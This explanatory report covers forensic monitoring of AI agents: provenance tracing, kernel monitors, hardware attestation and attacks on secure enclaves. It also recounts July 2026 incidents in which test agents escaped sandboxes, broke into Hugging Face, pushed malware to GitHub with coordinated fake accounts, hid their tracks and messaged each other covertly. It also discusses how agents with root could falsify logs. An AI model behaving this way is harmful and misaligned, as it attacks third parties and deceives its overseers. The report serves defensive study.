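Take the billing example again, and suppose the agent made its 14:05 edit through a small script. That night an invoice program, which has nothing to do with the agent, reads the price file and prepares the invoices. On Wednesday a customer complains about the amount. The graph looks like this:

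```
agent --> script --> price file --> invoice program --> invoice
     14:04     14:05          02:00              02:01
```

An investigator starts from the invoice and works backward, considering only earlier events at each step. If somebody had also edited the price file at 09:00 the next morning, the investigator could ignore that edit, because it could not have affected a program that read the file at 02:00.

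BackTracker, a research tool from 2003, worked backward through system events to find how an intruder had entered a Linux machine. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists some later work: a general vocabulary for provenance from the standards body W3C; Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow, which record provenance for a whole machine; and PROV-AGENT, which extends the W3C vocabulary to agents.

Most of the newest monitors for agents use eBPF, a part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to a kind of event, such as the start of a process, and the kernel runs it whenever that event occurs. This lets the administrator add monitoring without rebuilding the kernel or changing the agent. Before a program is loaded, the kernel's verifier rejects it unless the verifier can establish that the program will finish and will use memory only in permitted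 ways. The program can also discard irrelevant events so that they don't have to be copied out of the kernel.

### Following an agent's influence through files

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to mark an agent's process and pass the mark to other things the process affects. It defines four rules.

| Event | What happens to the mark | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| A marked process starts another | The new process gets it | The script, at 14:04 |
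| A marked process writes to a file | The file gets it | The price file, at 14:05 |
| A process reads a marked file | The process gets it | The invoice program, at 02:00 |
| A marked process ends | The process that started it gets it | The agent, which already has it |

The last rule is there for short-lived helper programs, which may fetch something for their parent and vanish. Cui and colleagues write the rules as matrix algebra over the whole machine, but for a single event in which u affects v, they come down to this:

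m(v) ← m(v) ∨ m(u)

Here m is 1 for anything with the mark and 0 for anything without it, and ∨ means "or". The monitor also sends each event out of the kernel as an edge, and ordinary software later assembles these edges into the graph.

Cui and colleagues' main test resembles the invoice case. An agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, then read the renamed file through a helper program and wrote to its own log. They also ran Langfuse, a tool that collects the traces an agent application reports about itself, on the same workload. Its trace covered only the agent's side. Agent-Warden linked the agent's activity to the separate script's in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two machines.

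The comparison is fair but limited. Langfuse could have made the connection if the second script had passed on the right identifier, but there is no reason to expect that from a program written without the agent in mind. The researchers built the workload to produce exactly the chain that the rules predict, so the 120 successes show that the rules work as written, but not how often they would link the right things in a busy office.

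The marks on files may also not last long enough. They exist only in the computer's memory, and they disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel clears its cached information about a file. The test included a read that came tens of seconds after the agent had finished, but in the billing example the mark would have to survive from 14:05 until 02:00, and it might not.

### Linking events to the model's messages

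Agent-Warden can connect the invoice to the agent, but not to anything the user or the model wrote. A write to the price file looks the same whether the user asked for a new price or the agent made one up to pass a test. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. Tools that record prompts capture what an agent was trying to do and tools that record system calls capture what happened, but neither kind connects the two.

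AgentSight records both. Messages between an agent and its model normally travel encrypted, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library on the agent's machine. They copy each outgoing message just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Other eBPF programs record processes, files and connections. AgentSight then uses three clues to match a reply with the events it led to:

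1. The process that acted descends from the agent's own process.
2. The event came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model checks the combined record for anything suspicious. In one test, an agent followed a program's build instructions to a web page, where a hidden prompt got it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Another test tracked six coding agents at once, and 3,153 events remained after merging. Working out which of several agents is responsible for an outcome is a separate problem.

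The clues are suited to actions that promptly follow a reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first two fail if an agent schedules a job for later. The system's scheduler runs the job, so the process doesn't descend from the agent, and it may run hours after the reply.

Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, gives each new prompt a number and attaches it to the running process. The number passes to the files and connections that the process uses, much as Agent-Warden's mark does. Bao and colleagues tried it on a harmful job that an agent had scheduled at a user's request, and traced the job's later network connection back to that request. In a second case, an agent in one session wrote an instruction into a project file, and an agent in a later session read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. They tested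 its accuracy only on these two cases, and acknowledge that they have not measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

None of this slows an agent down much.

| System | What it records | Test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model messages, and system events of the agent and its descendants | Three programming jobs, three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files, anywhere the mark spreads | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |
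| AgentLoupe | Model messages, processes, files and connections, with the number of the prompt | Three programming jobs, five runs each | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| AgentSpy | Commands, files and network connections | Twelve comparisons, ten runs each with and without monitoring | No significant difference |

The smallest figures are hard to tell from noise. Agent-Warden's 0.2% overhead has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. In eight of AgentSpy's twelve comparisons, the typical run was faster with the monitoring on, which can only be chance. Ten runs are too few to detect anything but a large slowdown. Still, the overhead appears to be a few percent, and an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model anyway.

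### What has to stay trustworthy

Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries that AgentSight monitors tamper-proof, which is too strong. Cui and colleagues, who are more careful, assume that the kernel, the verifier and the privileged program that loads the monitor all remain trustworthy, and that the agent has not gained kernel-level powers. They add that eBPF's checks limit what a monitoring program can do but are not an absolute security boundary.

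The assumption seems reasonable for an agent with an ordinary account. The invented billing agent could not have switched off such a monitor at 14:05. If it later gained root, only events the monitor had already sent to another machine, preferably into a tamper-evident log, would remain good evidence. The monitor also cannot prove that it was genuine when it started, so that proof must come from the hardware. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of either protection.

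No monitor covers everything, and an agent that knew what a monitor covers might also try to act outside that coverage. Records go missing for more ordinary reasons too. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a tool for investigating attacks, mentions logs that organizations delete to save space, events lost to overly aggressive filtering, and devices that are hard to collect data from.

### When everything seems connected

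Agent-Warden's rules never remove a mark from a running process. Suppose the system's scheduler started the invoice program. When that program ends, the fourth rule gives the scheduler the mark. Every job the scheduler starts after that gets the mark under the first rule, as does every file those jobs write. By the end of the week, many of the machine's processes and files would carry a mark that traces back to one edit of a price file.

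Investigators call this dependency explosion, and it was a problem for provenance graphs long before anyone used them on agents. *HADES* (2024), which is about attacks on company networks, explains the usual cause. When a program runs for a long time, a conservative monitor has to treat everything the program has read as a possible cause of everything it writes later. If an email server has received 10,000 messages, the next one it sends would have 10,000 possible causes. Files that programs routinely read and update add to the problem. For example, a Linux shell typically reads a file of past commands when it starts and adds to it when it closes, so each session seems to depend on all the earlier ones.

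Provenance graphs become far too large to read. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that they can exceed a million edges, and cites a survey in which managers of security products wanted about 10 to 100. Reducing a million edges to 100 means removing 9,999 of every 10,000 without losing the ones that matter. *SherAgent* finds that existing tools still keep many irrelevant nodes.

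One remedy is to divide a long-running program's activity into units and assume that influence stays within a unit. *HADES* uses login sessions, and AgentLoupe uses prompts. Each new independent prompt starts a new chain, and if the agent had picked up an older number from some file, AgentLoupe notes the connection but keeps the chains apart. Prompts suit an assistant that gets many small requests. They will help less with an agent that works for hours on one prompt and reads hundreds of files, because all of that ends up in the same chain. Bao and colleagues concede that the risk of dependency explosion remains.

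An edge in such a graph means that one thing could have affected another, so the graph is better for ruling out a cause than for confirming one. If the recording is complete and no path leads from the agent to the invoice, the agent didn't cause the error. If a path exists, the agent may have caused it, and the investigator still has to check what the files contained.

### Influence that passes through text

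With language models, even the contents of what an agent reads and sends may not show what led it to act. Suppose an agent reads the user's instructions and a web page, then sends an email. The system-level record shows a connection to a website and, a little later, a connection to a mail server, but the system calls don't indicate which of the two texts led to the email.

According to *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), older methods of tracking data tend to miss three ways in which text influences an agent. The agent may paraphrase what it read, leaving no phrase for a program to match. The text may change which action the agent takes without appearing in the action. Or the agent may save the text in its memory and use it days later, in a seemingly unrelated session.

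Their tool, NeuroTaint, works on the finished record of a run. It looks for similar meanings as well as matching words, and follows what goes into and out of the agent's memory. If it finds no similarity, it tests for causation by replacing the suspect text with something neutral and assessing whether the agent would still have taken the action. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had constructed, half with real influence and half without. It found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier method that relies mainly on which tools fed into which, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, hardly better than guessing. NeuroTaint also found 37 of the 40 cases in which the text had changed the agent's decision without showing up in the result.

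This is good performance on a hard problem, although the main results come from the researchers' own benchmark and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The larger difficulty is that NeuroTaint requires the full record of prompts, tool calls, memory operations and the agent's written reasoning. An investigator who used kernel records to avoid relying on the agent's account therefore has to use part of that account to explain why something happened. Bühler and colleagues did the same on a small scale, looking at the transcript when the system-level summary left a run's purpose unclear.

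Wang and colleagues call a link in a graph instrumented if software recorded it as it happened, inferred if a person or a model worked it out afterwards, and declared if it relies on the agent's own statement. For example, a recorded link showing that the script wrote to the price file at 14:05 is instrumented. If a person or a model later concludes that the script did so because a test was failing, that link is inferred. If the agent gives the failing test as the reason in its chain of thought, the link is declared, which they rank as the weakest of the three types. They warn against reporting a single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes these types.

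### What monitoring exposes about users

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both copy the text of conversations that people encrypted to keep private. The record includes whatever a user types to an agent on the machine, such as medical questions, drafts of private letters and passwords. Both systems then have another language model analyze the record. If an outside company runs that model, the text leaves the machine a second time.

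Files on disk are just as revealing. OpenClaw stores users' messages and attachments, and keeps the key to its Telegram account in its main settings file, so anyone who images the disk to investigate the agent also gets all of these. *Soei* reports that coding agents' session logs may contain secrets too. A monitor that covers the whole machine also collects information about people who never used the agent. In the billing example, Agent-Warden would follow the mark into the invoice program and could record which customers' files that program wrote.

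Some designs collect less. Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts, and AgentSpy's summaries list the names of commands, files and servers without the contents of the files. Names can still reveal a lot, and a command may contain a password. Such records would show a company whether its agent touched the price file, but not what led the agent to do it. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.

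## Can hardware vouch for the software that keeps the record?

Recorders and monitors are programs, so a log is only as reliable as the program that writes it. If the billing agent gained root, it could replace the company's recorder with a version that skips the price file. The new version could chain, sign and publish its entries as the old one did, and identify itself as the original. Network engineers call this the "lying endpoint" problem, in which malicious software on a device can also keep the device from reporting that anything is wrong.

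*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a way to check what software routers and firewalls are running, and the same method works on the computers that agents use. A separate chip stores hashes of the software that the machine started and signs them when an outsider asks. This signed, hardware-based statement of which software a machine has loaded is called an attestation.

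### Measured boot

The chip is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. It contains between eight and 24 registers, each large enough for one hash. Programs cannot write to these registers directly. They can only ask the chip to extend one, which means that the chip joins the register's current value to a new hash, hashes the two together and stores the result:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ H(component))

PCR stands for platform configuration register, and the other symbols mean the same as in the hash chain formula. When the machine restarts, the register resets to a fixed value, here all zeros.

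In a measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one and extends the register before starting it. Take a machine with three components. Built-in firmware starts the bootloader, the bootloader starts the kernel, and the kernel starts the company's recorder. Now suppose a culprit has installed an altered kernel that hides some edits from the recorder. (The hashes are made up and shortened.)

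| Component | Its hash | Register afterward | Its hash, with the altered kernel | Register afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0000 | – | 0000 |
| Bootloader | e41a | 5b07 | e41a | 5b07 |
| Kernel | 93cd | d2f6 | 1f88 | 60ae |
| Recorder | 7a30 | 8e19 | 7a30 | b45c |

The genuine machine ends at 8e19 and the altered one at b45c, even though the recorder is the same in both. By the time the altered kernel runs, the bootloader has already added the kernel's hash, 1f88, to the register. The kernel could still send the chip a false hash for the recorder, but it cannot remove its own hash. To reach 8e19, it would have to find an input that produces that value, which nobody can feasibly do. Restarting the machine clears the register but also restarts the measuring. In effect, the chip holds the latest hash of a hash chain that software can add to but not rewind.

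Nothing measures the firmware code that takes the first measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues state that everyone has to assume this measurement is correct, and that if it isn't, none of the later ones can be trusted. Manufacturers can protect the code by making it unchangeable or by allowing only signed updates.

On a real machine, software up to the kernel starts in the same order every time, so a manufacturer can publish a single correct value. After that, programs start in varying order, which changes the final value, so the machine also keeps an event log of every hash it sent to the chip. A checker runs the list through the formula, compares the result with the register, and then examines the entries one by one. The event log doesn't need its own signature, because changing an entry would produce a value that doesn't match the register.

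On Linux, a component called the Integrity Measurement Architecture can add programs launched after startup to the list, which may then cover thousands of files. An agent's machine would be hard to check this way, because agents write and run new scripts all day, and a list of approved hashes can't include a script written five minutes ago. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest keeping rare, important events in a separate register from routine ones. That would probably help here, since the recorder could have its own register.

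The recorder's settings need measuring as well, because a genuine recorder with no rules about what to log would record nothing. By convention, most registers come in pairs, one for code and one for its settings.

### Signed quotes

To learn what is in the registers, an outsider asks for a quote, which is a copy of their values signed by the TPM. The exchange has four steps:

1. The outsider picks a new random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
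2. The TPM puts the register values and the nonce together and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The machine sends back the quote and the event log.
4. The outsider checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the event log, and compares each hash in the log with a list of approved ones.

The machine's operating system passes the quote along, but any change it makes would invalidate the signature, so a compromised endpoint cannot simply falsify the quote.

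The nonce prevents replay, in which a machine saves a quote while it is healthy and presents it again after a break-in. A compromised machine might also present a quote from a different, healthy machine. To rule this out, the manufacturer issues certificates that tie the signing key to the machine's serial number, and the outsider checks that the machine at the other end of the connection has that serial number. This depends on the chip staying in its original machine. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a counterfeit device containing a stolen TPM may look authentic, so they want owners to guard their equipment physically.

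### Attester, verifier and relying party

The IETF, which published the Certificate Transparency standard, has also published a general vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles and four supporting ones. In the billing example, the company could assign them as follows.

| Role | Task | In the billing example |
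|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The agent's machine, with its TPM |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A server that the security team runs elsewhere |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's judgment | The log store, which accepts entries only from machines that pass |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved hashes | The manufacturer and the authors of the recorder |
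| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging the evidence | The security team |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on the verifier's judgment | The team that runs the log store |

Separating the verifier from the relying party spares the log store from having to interpret thousands of hashes or keep up with every new kernel version. The log store needs to trust only the verifier, which signs its results.

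The same company may run both the agent's machine and the verifier, in which case its customers have only its word that the machine passed. They could instead examine the quote themselves or choose their own verifier. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that such evidence reveals a lot about a machine, including any outdated software that an attacker could exploit.

### What a passing quote shows

A passing quote shows only that a particular chip has received a particular series of hashes since its last restart. If the first measurement was accurate and each component measured the next correctly, then the machine loaded the software on the list.

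Suppose the agent's machine starts at 08:00 with genuine software, the agent gains root at 14:10, and the company requests a quote at 15:00. If the agent launched a replacement recorder and the machine measures programs launched after startup, the list contains an unfamiliar hash and the quote fails. But the quote passes if the agent tampered with the genuine recorder while it was running, because this adds no new hash. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of running programs out of their design and describe it as a problem many researchers are still working on.

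Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows when the machine signed its evidence but not when the machine collected that evidence. The 15:00 quote has a fresh signature on hashes from 08:00. Even a fresh measurement could be out of date a moment later.

A hash also identifies a program without showing whether it is any good. The released version of SWE-agent, which left tool calls out of its records, would have matched its approved hash every time. A kernel with a known security hole also passes if its hash is still on the approved list. The list itself may be wrong if an insider alters the software before the supplier signs the hashes, and Fedorkow and colleagues call such tampering particularly hard to spot.

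Finally, even an unmodified recorder can receive false information. Attestation could prove that Zhang's recorder was running unmodified, but the recorder would still log a false test result if the agent reported one.

### Keeping the recorder's key in a protected environment

A TPM can show which recorder a machine started, but it doesn't protect that recorder from a program with root. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide that protection. It is an area of a processor that encrypts its own memory and keeps out other software, including the operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that TEEs aim to preserve privacy and integrity even when an attacker has root and can change any other software on the machine.

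Intel's older trusted execution environment (TEE), SGX, protects part of one program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia offers a similar feature for its graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says all of these are meant to ensure correct computation as well as privacy. A TEE can also attest to its contents by signing a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains.

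The recorder starts inside the TEE, where it creates and keeps its signing key. The processor then attests to the recorder's code and to the public half of the key, which others use to check signatures. Anyone who trusts the processor can then conclude that an entry with a valid signature came from that program.

If the key were in an ordinary file, an agent with root could copy it and sign any entry on any machine. Forward security, the scheme that erases old keys, would protect earlier entries, but the agent would still have the current key. With a TEE, the agent never gets any key. The agent could still stop the recorder or cut off its network connection, so the company also needs sequence numbers and regular "still running" entries to notice when entries are missing.

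The agent might also control what the recorder receives. A recorder in a TEE has no direct view of the rest of the machine, so another program has to pass events to it. If that program is the kernel and the agent controls it, the TEE will sign false events. The recorded time may also be false. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot rely on the one outside. The 1995 murder alibi had the same weakness. Promptly sending each entry to a log elsewhere that adds its own timestamp would limit the damage.

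It therefore seems better to put the recorder on a route the agent's actions have to take than on the agent's own machine. Sardianos and colleagues propose this in *HANSARD*. Their recorders, which they call witnesses, sit at five points: calls to a model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of a task to another agent. Each witness keeps its signing key in a TEE, and the agents cannot give it instructions through the content it records. *HANSARD* is a design, not a working system, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether recording at all five points would be practical under a full workload. They don't assume that every witness is honest, and they think a dishonest one can be exposed only by comparing its records with those of a different organization.

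*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies TEEs to another kind of record, the result of a safety test on an AI model. A developer may not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may not want to show the developer its test questions. If both go into a TEE with an agreed testing program, neither side has to see the other's material, and the attestation shows outsiders which program produced the score. As with any quote, the attestation would be just as valid for a badly designed test. The paper also notes that everyone still depends on the makers of the hardware.

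### The physical attacks of 2025

In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, all of which require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Researchers | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Protection defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, with others | Limited access to the motherboard | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
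| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, including its attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik | Access to the server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |

KU Leuven mentions data center maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways an attacker could reach a motherboard, and says the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace. The missing trace is the worst part for anyone who wants to use a TEE to protect evidence, because there might be no sign of the break-in that made a forged record possible.

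WireTap went beyond reading private data. The researchers also extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail extended the work to servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory, which the latest TEEs use. According to Schneier on Security, the attack takes three minutes. Earlier research had priced the necessary equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts that a hobbyist could buy.

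Researchers took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign a false attestation on any processor. They also tried this on software that people use to host AI. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. In one test, the researchers presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

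The manufacturers accept the findings but regard such attacks as outside the protection they promise. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, announce no fixes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD has made at least one exception in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers fixes, as an additional precaution, for a different flaw that also requires physical access.

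This position is consistent, since the manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centers where the operator guards the machines. But Chuang and colleagues observe that many customers choose a TEE so that they don't have to trust the operator.

### An agent with commands and an operator with a screwdriver

For a company that oversees its own agent, the physical attacks matter fairly little. The agent can send commands but cannot attach equipment to a motherboard, and the company has no reason to attack its own evidence while it is investigating what the agent did. An attested recorder with its key in a TEE is a real obstacle to an agent that has gained root in its own virtual machine.

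When the company itself is under suspicion, an attested log from a server in its own building would add little to its word to a regulator or an injured customer. The company holds the machine and controls its operating system, which is all the access that TEE.fail requires. An audit score from a developer's own server has the same weakness. Running the test in a data center that neither the developer nor the auditor controls would reduce that weakness.

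If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, someone who has extracted a key from one can also use it elsewhere to impersonate a protected machine. Some operators of TEE networks have responded by checking that a processor is in a known data center, or by accepting only particular processors in places they consider secure. Birkholz and colleagues had already described the second approach, in which a verifier trusts specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made. A company that knows which servers its agents use could adopt this approach fairly easily.

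Attackers do not always need physical access to get around hardware protections. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, showed that software alone could defeat AMD's SEV-SNP and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the disclosure to April 2026 and describes the attacker as a malicious cloud host who gains full access to memory that was supposed to be protected. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says the problem affects only some Zen 5 processors and can be exploited only by attackers with administrative privileges, and it lists released and planned fixes.

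An agent confined to a virtual machine doesn't have those privileges. It would first have to break out and take over the underlying server, but after that it wouldn't need anyone's physical help. TPMs can also have flaws. TechSpot reports that Intel researchers found one in the TPM reference code, which AMD's processors also use, and that corrected code had been available for months before AMD published its bulletin.

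Unlike the physical attacks, these flaws have fixes. Startup firmware is among the first things a machine measures, so a verifier can usually refuse machines that have not installed the latest version. That check is less reliable when the flaw itself lets an attacker forge the report of those measurements.

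## How were the AI agent intrusions of July 2026 discovered?

In July 2026, agents taking hacking tests attacked real people and organizations. Two cases are especially well documented. One occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute, and in the other, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In both cases, ordinary security monitoring raised the first effective alarm, days after the activity began.

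### The AI Security Institute's Tor alert

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks it uses for hacking tests. In each test, an agent works alone over many steps on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also given the agents open internet access to download tools, so a connection to an outside website was not suspicious in itself.

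On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July.

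The alert was partly due to luck. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without those restrictions, it might have connected to GitHub directly, and that traffic would have looked normal on a machine with open internet access. Like the router log in the billing example, the alert by itself showed that data had left the machine but not what the agent was doing.

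The reviewers scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs automatically, and experts then examined them by hand. In them, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

AISI describes only one alert, which led the team to one run. If there were no other alerts, general monitoring detected one of the ten runs, and the reviewers found the other nine only by searching for them.

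AISI's technical report reconstructs the most serious run over about 34 hours. Extracts in a blog post by Willison (2026) set the agent's public comments on GitHub beside summaries of its reasoning. The two records complement each other. On GitHub, one account defended the code and another, apparently a different person, said it had checked the code independently. The reasoning shows that the same agent planned both comments and timed the second so that it would not look coordinated. GitHub's record, which is on another company's servers, confirms that the agent actually posted them. (The agent also edited some of its earlier public activity to look harmless.)

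People on GitHub had also noticed the malware. One user warned publicly that the change contained it. The agent posted a rebuttal, so it was still running, and the user probably recognized the attack before AISI did. The user could not have known that the attack came from a government institute's test. The attack failed because a human maintainer refused the code, and the Tor alert played no part in that.

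AISI acknowledges that its monitoring caught the traffic "after the fact" and was not designed to watch a test in progress. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens, along with finer control over which sites an agent can reach. This control should also produce better evidence. If an agent may contact only five sites, an attempt to reach a sixth stands out more than it would among the thousands of connections made with open internet access.

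### Hugging Face's weekend alerts

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they reached it anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and tried to get them. On the way, they took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

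Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own telemetry, the event reports that its machines send automatically. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates real signals from daily noise in these reports, and that several signals together pointed to a break-in. Taken alone, each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation, according to SANS, a security training organization.

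The warning then took too long to reach a person. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the system connected the signals but underrated their severity and didn't alert the staff on call. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which nobody had a unified view of the attack as it happened. Both say the alerts should have been rated more severe. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

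### Rebuilding 17,600 actions from two sets of logs

Hugging Face's own logs covered what the agents did on its platform, but the agents had sent their commands from the outside sandbox. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators matched the commands in those logs with entries in the platform's logs, particularly those from the machines that process datasets. They recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. noze gives the number for each day.

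| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping from OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

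During the first two days, which account for 28% of the actions, the agents were not yet inside Hugging Face's production systems. The company's internal logs presumably had little about this period, so the reconstruction must rely heavily on evidence from the sandbox.

The sandbox's logs are weak evidence because the agents had root on the sandbox and could have altered or deleted them. Hugging Face's logs are better evidence but still open to doubt, since the agents gained root on at least one of its machines. The reconstruction is convincing mainly because the two sets of logs match. To fake an action in both, an agent would have had to make consistent changes on two companies' systems. The reconstruction therefore rates about C4, or "probable", on Casey's scale.

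OpenAI later published a technical report, based partly on its own records, that largely agrees with Hugging Face's account but differs on some times. Hugging Face dates the first root-level command on the outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI says the agents first ran code there at 08:30. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself, so its earlier time seems more likely, but a clock error or a different way of counting could also explain the gap.

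The total is a minimum because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs. Most of the actions it includes failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Investigators had the logs but could not read everything in them at first, because the agents had encoded much of what they stole. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, noze reports. Investigators found the rest after recovering the key. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the agents were careless and often left encryption keys behind. Investigators might not be able to reconstruct a future intrusion this way if the agents avoid such mistakes.

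The number of entries was another obstacle, so Hugging Face had language models go through the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

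Some traces were misleading. The agents had scattered code from security exercises across Hugging Face's systems, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where the staff couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance.

Other records helped Hugging Face rule out damage. The agents had read an internal database, but noze reports that the network logs showed no transfer large enough for bulk copying. It also reports that the company's published software packages still matched their expected hashes. These findings are useful because neither depends on having recovered every command. A missing log entry could hide an attempt to alter a package, but the altered package would still have the wrong hash.

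### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity but didn't know that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about a machine probing the research network | Linked the activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
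| 5 July | An alert after agents overloaded an internal server that supplied software packages | Found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server, took it offline and rebuilt it; resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | News of the breach at Hugging Face | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual requests to an identity system | Linked them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
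| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account | Contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies compared findings |

The first two alerts came before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders discovered that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages. OpenAI resumed the tests even though responders had seen this trace. It says that incident response leaders did not grasp how significant the discovery was, and admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

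A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July. Agents had started it six days after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July, a period that covers the whole Hugging Face intrusion. Without the second attack, it might have taken considerably longer to find out about the first.

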